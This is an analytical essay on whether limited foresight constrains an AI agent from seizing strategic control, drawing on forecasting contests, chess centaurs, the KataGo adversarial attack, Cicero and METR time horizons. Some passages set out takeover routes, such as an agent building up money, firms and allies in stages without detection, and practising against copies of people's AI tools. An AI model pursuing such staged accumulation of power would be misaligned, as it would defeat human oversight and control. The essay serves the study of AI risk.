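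Barak's point is that anyone who knew the two growth rates could choose correctly. But with shocks of that size, it would take about 250 years of records to tell the policies apart with ordinary statistical confidence. Someone who understood why one policy worked better could know much sooner, so better analysis could have a large effect over a long horizon. An AI adviser might well supply that analysis, though, and a human board can weigh a claim such as "this raises growth by two points."

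Choosing the right simple rule can itself be difficult. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. They usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust slightly, which works in most fields. For AI, extrapolating from scaling laws may have worked better. Both rules are simple, and the usual one failed in the field that matters most to this dispute. (Some experts put the misses down to a single run of bad luck, since advances in AI tend to come together.)

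Kosoy also described how a planner might use slow trends. Many processes run at once on different timescales, and the current state of the faster ones steers the slower ones. A planner can decide where the slow processes should go and work backwards to what needs doing this year. For example, a government that expects its population to age can decide how many nurses it will need in 20 years, then how many training places it will need in 10 years, without having to forecast elections.

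A planner who revises often doesn't need a long forecast either. A crew sailing across an ocean gets a new weather forecast every day and changes course accordingly. Under the formula above, if a planner takes a fresh measurement at every interval τ, the error never exceeds e0·exp(λτ), however long the journey lasts. If the error doubles every month and the planner measures again every month, it never exceeds twice its starting value.

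Barak and Edelman argue mainly against strategies that involve an enormous tree of moves and countermoves. In a footnote, they list what a takeover might require, such as setting up companies to earn money, running successful political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories without being detected. An agent could do such things in stages, accumulating money and allies that would be useful in almost any future and changing its plans as events unfolded. Unpredictability would ruin a plan that depended on 50 correct guesses in a row, but it wouldn't stop an agent from pursuing a distant goal. People can also revise their plans, so this approach favours an agent only if the agent revises faster or judges its position better. Revising plans also works poorly for steps that nobody can undo, such as starting a war.

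### How well AI forecasts so far

Forecasting contests test one part of planning. They are usually scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions whose answers nobody knows yet. According to Epoch AI, some come from prediction markets and others from databases of events and prices.

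In one comparison, the best language models of 2024 forecast about as well as the general public. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports scores, where lower is better, of 0.096 for superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and around 0.121 for the public. Leading models scored about 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecast on market questions and 0.136 when they couldn't. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professionals' lead over AI systems on the forecasting platform Metaculus grew from 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 to 20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

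The gap then closed quickly, at least on some measures. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. On 5 September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimates he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

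The institute found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters, but this doesn't show that they were equally accurate. The p-value of 0.41 could easily result from equal accuracy, or from a modest difference tested on too few questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so improving AI systems are being compared with fixed human scores. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and has an interest in the result, but the objection is fair, and the institute planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026. The Cup had live human competitors, though not necessarily the best in the world. Even equal accuracy would be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't become meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events.

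Some of the AI systems' accuracy may also come from copying live market prices, which Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that entrants can do. In *The Copier Line* (2026), the pseudonymous Dominus compared entrants' forecasts on market questions with the prices they had been given. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026. Among those with enough resolved questions to judge, 442 did worse than the price and none reliably did better. The superforecasters didn't reliably beat the price either. The prices may have been close to the best anyone could do, or both groups may have been missing something.

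Neither contest tests Claim 1 directly, because their headline scores combine questions that look different distances ahead. A direct test would group the questions by how far ahead they asked forecasters to predict, and check whether the gap between strong and weak forecasters shrank as that time grew. The Cup's horizon is only four months. A forecaster at Mantic, an AI forecasting company, told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgment still has an edge when forecasting years ahead, but competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* includes an AI system's forecast of a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States will be halved by 2040, which nobody can score for 14 years.

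The evidence about people is better. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. If errors doubled every month, then by the formula above, seeing 240 days further would require a starting error about 256 times smaller, and superforecasters probably don't know the present that much better than other people do. Errors about political and economic events probably grow more slowly than that, or superforecasters gain mostly from better reasoning. Either way, skill still improved forecasts a good deal at ten months. But the comparison covers less than a year, and Barak and Edelman are mainly interested in strategies that take many years.

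Strategy also requires a harder kind of forecast, because a planner has to predict what would happen if it cut prices or moved its troops, while forecasting contests mostly test predictions of what will happen anyway. About a year before the Astral Codex Ten post, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Good results in the Metaculus Cup are therefore only weak evidence of skill at choosing actions. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but still thought AI was worse than the top superforecasters. They have turned to Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, to study cause and effect, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on.

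The way AI systems forecast also suits people who use them as tools. According to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, AI systems' great advantage is how much research they can do. In half an hour, an AI system can do work that would take him a week. One read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia. Each piece of this research is a bounded task whose result people can check, and top human forecasters already use AI for it.

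### Do leaders need exceptional cognitive ability?

For their other evidence, Barak and Edelman reproduce figures from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues, who used Swedish army entrance tests to compare men in different elite jobs.

| Occupation | Average cognitive score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
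| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

The chief executives of large firms earn three times as much as doctors but score lower on cognitive tests. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick processing of information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean. They think companies could be overlooking cleverer candidates, but that this is unlikely given how much chief executives are paid.

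That test is too demanding for these data. The army's scale has a mean of 5, a standard deviation of 2 and a maximum of 9, so even a perfect score is only two standard deviations above average, and no occupation could have passed. The table also contains evidence for the other side, because the chief executives' average rises with the size of the firm. That could mean more demanding jobs reward ability, or only that large firms recruit from better universities.

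Several people who replied to the essay disputed this argument, and one called it the weakest point. Companies choose chief executives imperfectly, and the job depends heavily on years of experience, which an army test at 18 can't measure. Kosoy added that business acumen, charisma and military genius exist even if IQ doesn't measure them. Barak agreed that talent for leadership exists but thought it depended on the situation. Steve Jobs, for example, succeeded at Apple but failed at his other computer company, NeXT. Kosoy replied that brilliant mathematicians also fail at some problems, and that a large enough gap in talent can still produce very one-sided results.

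A simple model makes the objection about other abilities more precise. Suppose that success as a chief executive depends equally on n unrelated traits, and that firms choose perfectly, taking people three standard deviations above the mean in overall ability. Those people will average 3/√n standard deviations above the mean on each trait. With 12 traits that is 0.87, almost exactly the cognitive score of the large-firm executives, so their modest scores are compatible with an enormous premium on overall ability. But cognitive ability would then be only one trait in 12, and an AI system that was superhuman at that and ordinary at everything else would not be an outstanding chief executive. It would have to be better at many of the other traits too, including some, such as winning trust, that depend on how people respond to it.

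Grace uses data on earnings to reach a conclusion similar to Barak and Edelman's. She cites rough estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, a real but not overwhelming advantage. She also notes that many people who become very successful through their minds, such as comedians and songwriters, do it by displaying their intelligence to an audience. Scientists and engineers, who use their intelligence to make decisions about the world, become rich and famous less often.

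All these figures describe differences among humans. One commenter objected that the human range may be tiny compared with what is possible in planning, in which case luck and circumstances could decide which executives succeed while a much better planner would still beat them all. Barak granted that he couldn't rule out something new happening at the equivalent of an IQ of 1,000, but he doubts it because of an analogy with computers. Once a computer passes a fairly low threshold, it can in principle carry out any computation, limited only by memory and speed. Barak and Edelman think humans passed a similar threshold, and that short-horizon AI can supply the additional memory and speed. Kosoy accepted the threshold for the sake of argument but replied that two computers past it can still differ vastly in efficiency.

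The human data are more relevant to an early strategic agent than to a superintelligence, because an early agent would be much closer to the human range. They suggest that a modest lead in raw cognitive ability would help, but probably less than experience, money or reputation. They don't show how much a system would gain if it also had superhuman memory and knew everything published about its industry.

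### Where there is room to be better than people

How much a superhuman planner could gain also depends on how close people already are to the best possible performance. Grace calls the remaining distance "headroom". Noughts and crosses has none, because a careful child can play it perfectly, and making forks has little. Chaotic problems can lack headroom too, even though people perform badly on them. She thinks AI probably can't predict the weather much further ahead than people can, because the atmosphere itself limits how far ahead anyone can predict.

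Grace expects more headroom where people use clumsy methods. Before calculators, someone might have guessed that machines would be much faster at arithmetic, because people can hold only a few digits in their heads. She suspects that people have similar handicaps in other fields, and says she seems to think about macroeconomics with her intuitions about water. There is also headroom where thinking takes up most of the time and doing the task twice as fast is twice as valuable. Medicine has less of this kind, because however quickly researchers think, they still have to wait for the patients in their trials. Overall, she guesses that there is a lot of headroom, though she doesn't consider it obvious.

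An AI may have almost no room to improve on human forecasts of the price of oil in five years, but it could do much better than a person at reading every contract a competitor has published. Human strategists can use tools for much of this kind of work, though. An AI strategist would have an advantage over them only on tasks that leave room for improvement and that people can't hand over in pieces, such as weighing thousands of facts against one another in a single judgment.

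In a contest, being slightly better at prediction can be valuable even when neither side can see far ahead. If one side can see six months ahead and the other seven, the side with the extra month can act first every time. Prediction markets work like this, because one trader's winnings are another's losses. Hindustan Times reports that a developer at the AI forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the betting exchange Kalshi. That was the sixth-best return in the exchange's history, so it doesn't show what AI forecasting systems usually earn, but it does show how much a trader can make without seeing years ahead.

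The same feature makes an advantage in a contest hard to keep. As more traders use good AI forecasters, prices become more accurate and traders have fewer mistakes to exploit. Grace imagines something similar in business, with a few rounds of attack and defence until everyone recognises the new strategies. An agent that wanted lasting control would have to win something during those rounds that its rivals couldn't later take back.

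## How human-machine teams have done against machines alone

People with the same tools as an AI agent can match it only if a person using a tool does about as well as a machine working alone. Chess has the longest record on this, because programs overtook the best players in the late 1990s and people then played alongside them for two decades. One reader cited this record against Grace's suggestion that agents may not be far superior to humans with tools. The reader pointed out that a human partner no longer improves a chess program's results, and thought the human would probably make them worse.

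### The rise and decline of advanced chess

In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½. Kasparov then proposed "advanced chess", in which each player consults a computer during the game. The first match was held in León, Spain, in June 1998. According to Internet Chess Club (2025), it was an attempt to show that a human guiding a computer was stronger than either alone. Kasparov drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In his essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov wrote that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Six games are weak evidence, but critics of the takeover argument would expect this result when both sides get the same good tool.

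Freestyle chess let teams use any programs, computers and human helpers. Juan Molina, a Spanish player writing as Ozymandias (2019), records eight PAL/CSS tournaments between May 2005 and April 2008, with $132,000 in prizes. Two American amateurs with three computers won the first, ahead of grandmasters who also had programs. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machines mattered more than the strength of the players or the hardware. Knowing the tool well also seems to have helped. Chess for All Ages' *Chess of the Future -or- Chess of the Past?* (2010) lists Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the leading program Rybka, as a winner of both the third and sixth events.

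Raw computing power could still win a tournament. Zor_champ, a team running the multiprocessor machine Hydra, won the second one, holding off a German human-computer team in the last round, according to ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* gives a broader comparison, using a stronger program from 2013 to grade 850 performances from the eight tournaments and about as many by programs playing alone in the same years. Human-computer teams took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often they chose the 2013 program's preferred move, but their errors were slightly larger on average than those of the programs. The teams were probably slightly ahead in those years.

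By 2014, the lead of human-machine teams over machines alone was hard to detect in chess. Each of the 30 entrants in the Freestyle Battle could play as a "centaur" (a human working with programs) or leave a program to play by itself. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reported the score after 18 of the 29 rounds. In 96 games against programs playing alone, centaurs had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13, or 55.7% of the points. If the two groups had been equally strong, a gap that large in either direction would occur by chance about once in 15 samples of this size. Centaurs had also played White, who moves first, in 54 of the 96 games. If the colours had been evenly divided, their results would have given them about 54%.

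The remaining human advantage depended on who had the better computer. In 30 of the 96 games, the centaurs faced a private program that ran on machines with up to 20 processor cores, and they scored 50%. Against all the other programs they scored 58%. Nickel thought people helped by picking promising plans, comparing programs that gave different answers and preparing for an opponent's known weaknesses. But they lost time operating the software, and they made mistakes. In one game a player trusted several programs that rated two moves about equal, and chose the one that led to a draw. The other move would have won, but only through a rook sacrifice that paid off about ten moves later. One program needed three minutes to find the win, and another still hadn't clearly found it after 80 minutes.

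Some of the results in the Freestyle Battle 2014 had little to do with chess skill. Molina (2014) wrote in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* that 95% of the chess was high-quality, and complained that other reports ignored the rest, which included missed games. Intagrand, a team of four that included a specialist in opening moves, won with 20.5 points from 29 games, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). Alvin Alcala of the Philippines came second, one point behind. He played alone, according to *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* (Ang, 2014).

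The last big freestyle tournament took place in 2017. Ozymandias's table in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* gives Zor, listed as a program playing alone, 11.5 points from 20 games, and the best three teams listed as centaurs 11 each. He thought Zor had benefited from easier opponents, and he found several errors in the official record of who had used human help. About nine games in ten were draws. Humans had therefore continued to add to machine play for roughly 20 years after Deep Blue, but there were large tournaments to measure this only in the second half of that period.

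### What correspondence chess now shows

Correspondence players have days or weeks for each move and may use any program. They don't face the time pressure that hurt centaurs, so humans ought to remain useful longest in this form of chess. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes how he used to win by out-researching his opponents. In 2017 he beat the Russian correspondence champion with a new twelfth move that he had thought of himself and checked by computer. Programs had missed the move because it appears to lose a piece until the analysis goes several moves deeper.

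Edwards won the 32nd world championship, which ended in 2022, but he says neural-network programs had by then made such wins very rare. He won two games and drew 14. One win came from an opponent's clerical error, and The Spectator Australia's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that the other came against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Only one of the other 120 games in the final ended in an ordinary win. The next final ended in 2025 with ten joint champions. According to Nickel's *Not all draws are the same* (2025), around 98% of games in many tournaments are draws. Organisers have begun testing a scoring system that gives extra credit for a draw with more pieces left.

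The last human contribution Edwards describes was long-range planning. In one game of the final he spent 37 moves manoeuvring to make his opponent advance a pawn, as part of a four-step plan that he thought the programs of the time couldn't see. The plan then needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules treat as a draw. He still thinks such slow manoeuvring may be people's main remaining hope. Barak and Edelman would expect human judgment to stay useful longest in plans of this kind, but by the early 2020s it was worth almost nothing even there.

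The draws don't show that people make the programs worse, because every serious correspondence player uses programs, so these tournaments only compare human-computer teams with each other. Near-perfect play by both sides also tends to end in a draw, which even a far better player could not turn into a win. Testing whether people still help or hurt would require entering unaided programs under the same time limits, preferably from unbalanced opening positions, where draws are less likely.

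Barak and Edelman accept that humans are "unnecessary" in chess, but expect a struggle for control to differ because people would have AI tools. Players in advanced chess also had such tools, and they still became unnecessary. Barak and Edelman's argument can still hold, but only because the tools differ. A chess program plays the whole game, including the strategy. A person can match it by copying its moves, but is then no longer the strategist. The human chief executive in Barak and Edelman's argument still chooses the strategy, so chess is evidence about what happens once a tool can do that too.

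### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

The best evidence for the human side comes from the board game Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone could download. They trained a second program only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and let it use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker didn't learn to play Go well, and amateurs could beat it.

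The best method in "Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" lured the Go program KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, and KataGo then failed to notice that the ring was about to be captured. How often this worked depended partly on how many positions KataGo examined before each move.

| KataGo's search per move | Estimated strength | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to top professionals | 100% of 1,048 games |
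| 4,096 positions | Much stronger than the best humans | 95.7% of 1,052 games |
| 10 million positions | Far beyond the best humans | 72% |

People could then use the trick without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a co-author of the paper, won 14 of 15 games against a leading program based on KataGo, the Financial Times reported in February 2023. The same method beat other superhuman Go programs that the attacker had never trained against.

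These results suggest that strength does not lie on a single scale. KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the attacker. An early strategic agent might likewise plan better than any human on average and still lose badly to people who had found a gap in its abilities. But Pelrine needed the attacking program to find KataGo's weakness. KataGo had been public for years, and until then skilled players had not turned the weakness into a reliable way to win.

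KataGo's developers tried to repair the fault by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the trick was under way. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this repair by training new attackers, one of which beat the strongest version from the end of 2023 in 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions a move. This attacker used a different trick, which made KataGo repeatedly give away two stones, but it worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply. The researchers also tried repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different kind of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the old attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. At the time of those tests, a human expert could still copy the attacks.

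The attackers could play as many practice games as they liked against a copy that never learned from its defeats, which people might not be able to do in a real conflict. Developers who kept a copy of a dangerous agent could search it for weaknesses in the same way, but they would have to do so before it acted, because once loose it could notice a losing pattern and change its behaviour. An agent could also obtain copies of the AI tools people rely on and practise against those.

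### Diplomacy and the value of advice

Diplomacy is closer to politics than chess or Go is. Seven players, each commanding a European power before the First World War, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves all at once. Only self-interest holds them to their promises. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022) reports on Cicero, a program that Meta's researchers entered in an online league under a human-sounding alias. Cicero predicted each player's likely moves, chose moves that did well against those predictions, and then wrote messages that fitted its plan. Over 40 games against 82 people, it averaged 25.8% of the available points, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

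Cicero's opponents had no AI tools, so its record doesn't show how an agent would do against people using them. The games also allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn. Wongkamjan and colleagues later ran two dozen games to find out what Cicero was good at. Their paper, *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), reports that Cicero consistently outplayed people through its choice of moves but was worse than they were at deceiving and persuading.

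In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu and colleagues adapted Cicero to suggest moves and messages to human players, who could ignore them. They ran a dozen games that mixed novices with experienced players and varied the kind of advice each player received. Novices with advice could compete with the experienced players and sometimes did better. The advice seemed to help even some players who didn't follow it, perhaps because it made them consider what a rival might be planning.

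This supports the critics on an important point, since people were able to use an agent's strategic skill. But a dozen games are too few to measure how much it helped them. The most important test would put advised humans against Cicero itself, with enough games to tell whether being free to refuse the advice raised or lowered their scores.

### Decisions outside games

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. If the better one performs at the 50th percentile, the combination is at about the 41st.

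The average includes both gains and losses, in a pattern much like the history of chess. Combining people with AI gave a gain of 0.46 standard deviations over the people alone where the people were better than the AI, but adding people caused a loss of 0.54 where the AI was better. Tasks that involved choosing between options showed losses overall, while creative tasks, such as producing a text or an image, showed a small gain that might have been due to chance. The data included far fewer creative tasks, and most of the AI systems were older than today's language models.

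Some simple arithmetic helps to explain the pattern. Suppose that a tool is right with probability a, that its user corrects a share c of its errors, and that the user also overrules a share s of its right answers. The user improves the results only if

c(1 − a) > s·a, or c/s > a/(1 − a).

If a tool is right 90% of the time, a user who sometimes overrules it must be at least nine times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one to match the tool's accuracy. If the tool is right 99% of the time, the user must be at least 99 times as likely. Users who can't do this do best by accepting every answer, which matches the tool's accuracy but makes no use of their own judgment. This calculation counts all errors equally, so it undervalues users who catch only the rare disastrous ones.

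Later trials in medicine fit this account. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases and let half the doctors use the language model GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Evidently, most of the doctors with access either failed to get the model's better answers out of it or didn't believe them.

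Human-AI teams did better in a second trial by the same group, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025). The trial asked 92 doctors how they would manage a patient's treatment, which involves weighing risks and preferences and often has no single right answer. Access to GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 percentage points, and doctors who had it did about as well as GPT-4 alone, though the uncertainty allowed for a difference of seven or eight points either way. Doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case.

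Ordinary members of the public did much worse with the same kind of tool. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the models named one in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used another source of their choice. Those consulting the models often left out important symptoms or overlooked a correct suggestion from the model. A team's performance therefore depends heavily on the user, and these users had no training with the tool.

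The benefits are clearer in forecasting, another skill that strategists need. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues had 991 people answer forecasting questions with the help of a language model. Two versions of the assistant improved accuracy by 24% to 28% over a control group that had a weaker model. The researchers had instructed one of the two to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened before. Some of the benefit must therefore have come from something other than good advice, such as people spending more time on the question.

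Evidence from real firms on business decisions is mixed. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis and colleagues studied 640 small-business owners in Kenya and gave a randomly chosen group of them a GPT-4-based adviser they could message by phone. On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue and profit, but owners whose businesses had been doing well gained about 15%, while those whose businesses had been doing badly lost about 8%. An exploratory analysis suggested that the weaker owners asked for help with harder problems. In Diplomacy, by contrast, advice helped novices catch up. One likely reason for the difference is that Cicero had access to the whole board, while the Kenyan adviser had only what the owners told it and couldn't determine which of its suggestions suited a particular shop.

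Large companies may get more from AI tools. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI produced work that was 0.24 standard deviations better, individuals with AI 0.37 better, and pairs with AI 0.39 better. Giving a person AI therefore helped at least as much as giving them a colleague. Neither this trial nor the Kenyan one tested an AI system working alone, so they show how much the tools help people but not whether people using them would keep up with an agent.

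### From games and trials to open conflict

A chess player and a program start with equal forces, and both know every legal move. Games finish within hours, and thousands of earlier ones are available for study. These conditions favour the machine because they let it practise against itself until it is far better than any person. In a struggle for control between an AI agent and people, neither side could rehearse the whole contest, so the agent would have to rely on skills it had learned elsewhere. People would probably start with most of the computers, money and legal authority, and a government might win by disconnecting the agent's computers, which isn't an option in chess.

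Unlike chess, where the rules define winning, open conflict has no agreed measure of success. Someone in a human-tool team has to decide whether a city is worth defending or a concession is acceptable, and a tool that excels at winning games can't settle that. People would therefore remain useful in such a team even if they were no longer the best judges of how to reach a given goal. The agent already has a goal of its own, so it doesn't need people to make these decisions.

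The lack of quick feedback may hurt people more than it hurts the agent. Freestyle players learned when to overrule their programs by playing many games and seeing which decisions had turned out badly. Users of a strategic adviser whose advice takes years to prove right or wrong would find it much harder to meet the condition in the formula above, that they overrule wrong answers far more often than right ones. Leaders could practise first in simulations and on smaller decisions, but a leader who had followed an adviser successfully through 50 minor disputes would still have little idea when to distrust it in the first major one.

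## How well AI agents now plan and act over long periods

Barak and Edelman predicted in 2022 that AI would be far more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive. Their main reason was that foresight is limited, but they also expected AI strategists to be hard to build, because developers would have to train them on long tasks and such training works badly.

### Learning from distant rewards

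In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, and its developers adjust it so that actions leading to a reward become more likely. Barak and Edelman claim that the training signal "may decrease exponentially with the length of the horizon" (Claim 4), because a dead end at any step leaves the whole attempt without a reward. If each step has a 1% chance of reaching a dead end, only about one in 23,000 attempts at a 1,000-step task succeeds, and developers learn very little from the rest.

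The chance of completing a long task depends heavily on the risk of a fatal mistake at each step. When this risk p is small, the chance of surviving H steps is about exp(−pH), so a system that makes a tenth as many fatal mistakes can attempt tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. At a risk of 0.1% per step, about 37% of 1,000-step attempts succeed. A language model that has learned from human text how programmers work starts with a far lower risk than a system that starts with random moves.

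A mistake is a dead end only if nobody can undo it. A programmer whose code fails a test can read the error message and try again, and so can an AI agent. If the agent repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, a 1% risk of a mistake becomes a 0.1% risk of a dead end. Failed attempts may also do little harm. A developer could run 23,000 attempts at fixing a program and score them all with automated tests, but a chief executive can't rerun a company to compare decisions. Claim 4 is therefore a much better argument about chief executives than about engineers, which suits Barak and Edelman's purpose.

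They wrote in 2022 that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train language models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, to reason through problems in mathematics and programming. A program can check the answers to many of these problems, so this success came in the area where Claim 4 is weakest. Experiments can now test how far skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones.

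### From minutes to hours

METR's time horizons are the best-known measurements of how well AI agents plan and act over long periods. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred software tasks and runs AI systems on the same tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each system gets about eight attempts at each task. METR then fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the logarithm of the time people took.

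METR's 50% time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A correction in March 2026 lowered METR's values for recent systems by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% time horizon of "at least 16 hours" and an 80% time horizon of about 3 hours. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable because it has few tasks that long. It also warned that its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. These measurements therefore can't establish the time horizons of the newest systems.

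The system's measured success rate is 50% on 16-hour tasks and 80% on 3-hour tasks. If every hour of work carried the same risk of failure, it would reach 80% on tasks of about 5 hours. The difference suggests that success depends on the kind of task as well as its length. The system still fails some short tasks, while it completes some very long ones.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown a little more than threefold a year. A 2026 forum post, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a large share of developers' spending on compute.

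A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times the 16 hours that METR could measure. Closing that gap would take about seven doublings, which is a little over two years if each doubling takes four months and about four years if each takes seven months. Starting from the 3-hour tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, it would take three to five and a half years. These estimates assume that the trend continues far beyond the longest tasks used to measure it.

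A system that could do a year of software work might still be unable to carry out a year-long plan, because METR's measure counts hours of human labour rather than calendar time. An agent might finish a 16-hour programming task in a few hours, but it would still have to wait two years to find out whether a price war had worked.

Long plans also need much greater reliability. Suppose a plan has ten stages, and the agent has a 50% chance of completing each one on a single attempt. If it can't retry any stage, the whole plan succeeds about once in a thousand tries. If it can tell when a stage has failed and make up to five independent attempts at each, the plan succeeds about 73% of the time. An agent that can reliably check each stage and retry it can therefore complete much longer plans than its success rate on single attempts suggests. Reliable checks are often available in software work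 but usually not in political campaigns.

### Running a business

Managing a shop is a small-scale version of a chief executive's job, since today's orders limit what the shop can sell next month. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested language models on running a simulated vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed the machine well in its best run, but its shortest run lasted only about 18 simulated days. In that run, the model assumed its orders had arrived before they had, so it didn't stock the machine. It then looked for a support team that didn't exist, emailed to say the business was closing, and sent an emergency message about fees that continued after the supposed closure.

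In Project Vend (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, which created *Vending-Bench*, had a Claude model run a small shop with real customers in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Employees talked it into giving discounts, and the shop lost money.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five much newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on a larger simulated business. Each agent managed 20 vending machines in factories, offices, campuses and other sites for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. It chose from 1,372 products, set the prices and ordered stock that took three days to reach a shared warehouse. It paid 35 yuan for each day staff visited a machine and was fined 1,000 yuan for selling an expired product. The researchers modelled the customers on six months of sales from 99 real machines, and the agents had to work out demand from what sold.

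Four of the five agents did worse than a rule-based stock-control program. Some improved on individual measures, but the costs of storing products and visiting machines offset much of the gain. The agents also had trouble choosing actions that were possible, managing the stock they had committed to, and turning feedback into better policies.

Four of the five agents did worse over six months than a simple stock-control program that faced the same unpredictable customers. Their results therefore show poor management rather than a limit on what any manager could foresee, and they give Barak and Edelman less support than they might seem to. The comparison included no people. A human manager who ran the program would have beaten most of the agents, but an agent with access to it might have done so too. The test also left out the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might have done better.

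### Research without a known answer

Research takes some strategy as well as engineering, because researchers must choose an approach before they know whether it will lead anywhere. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished, human-written papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data starts receiving a different kind of data. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and additional computing power to write a paper on each question. The human authors then reviewed the agent's papers as if for a conference.

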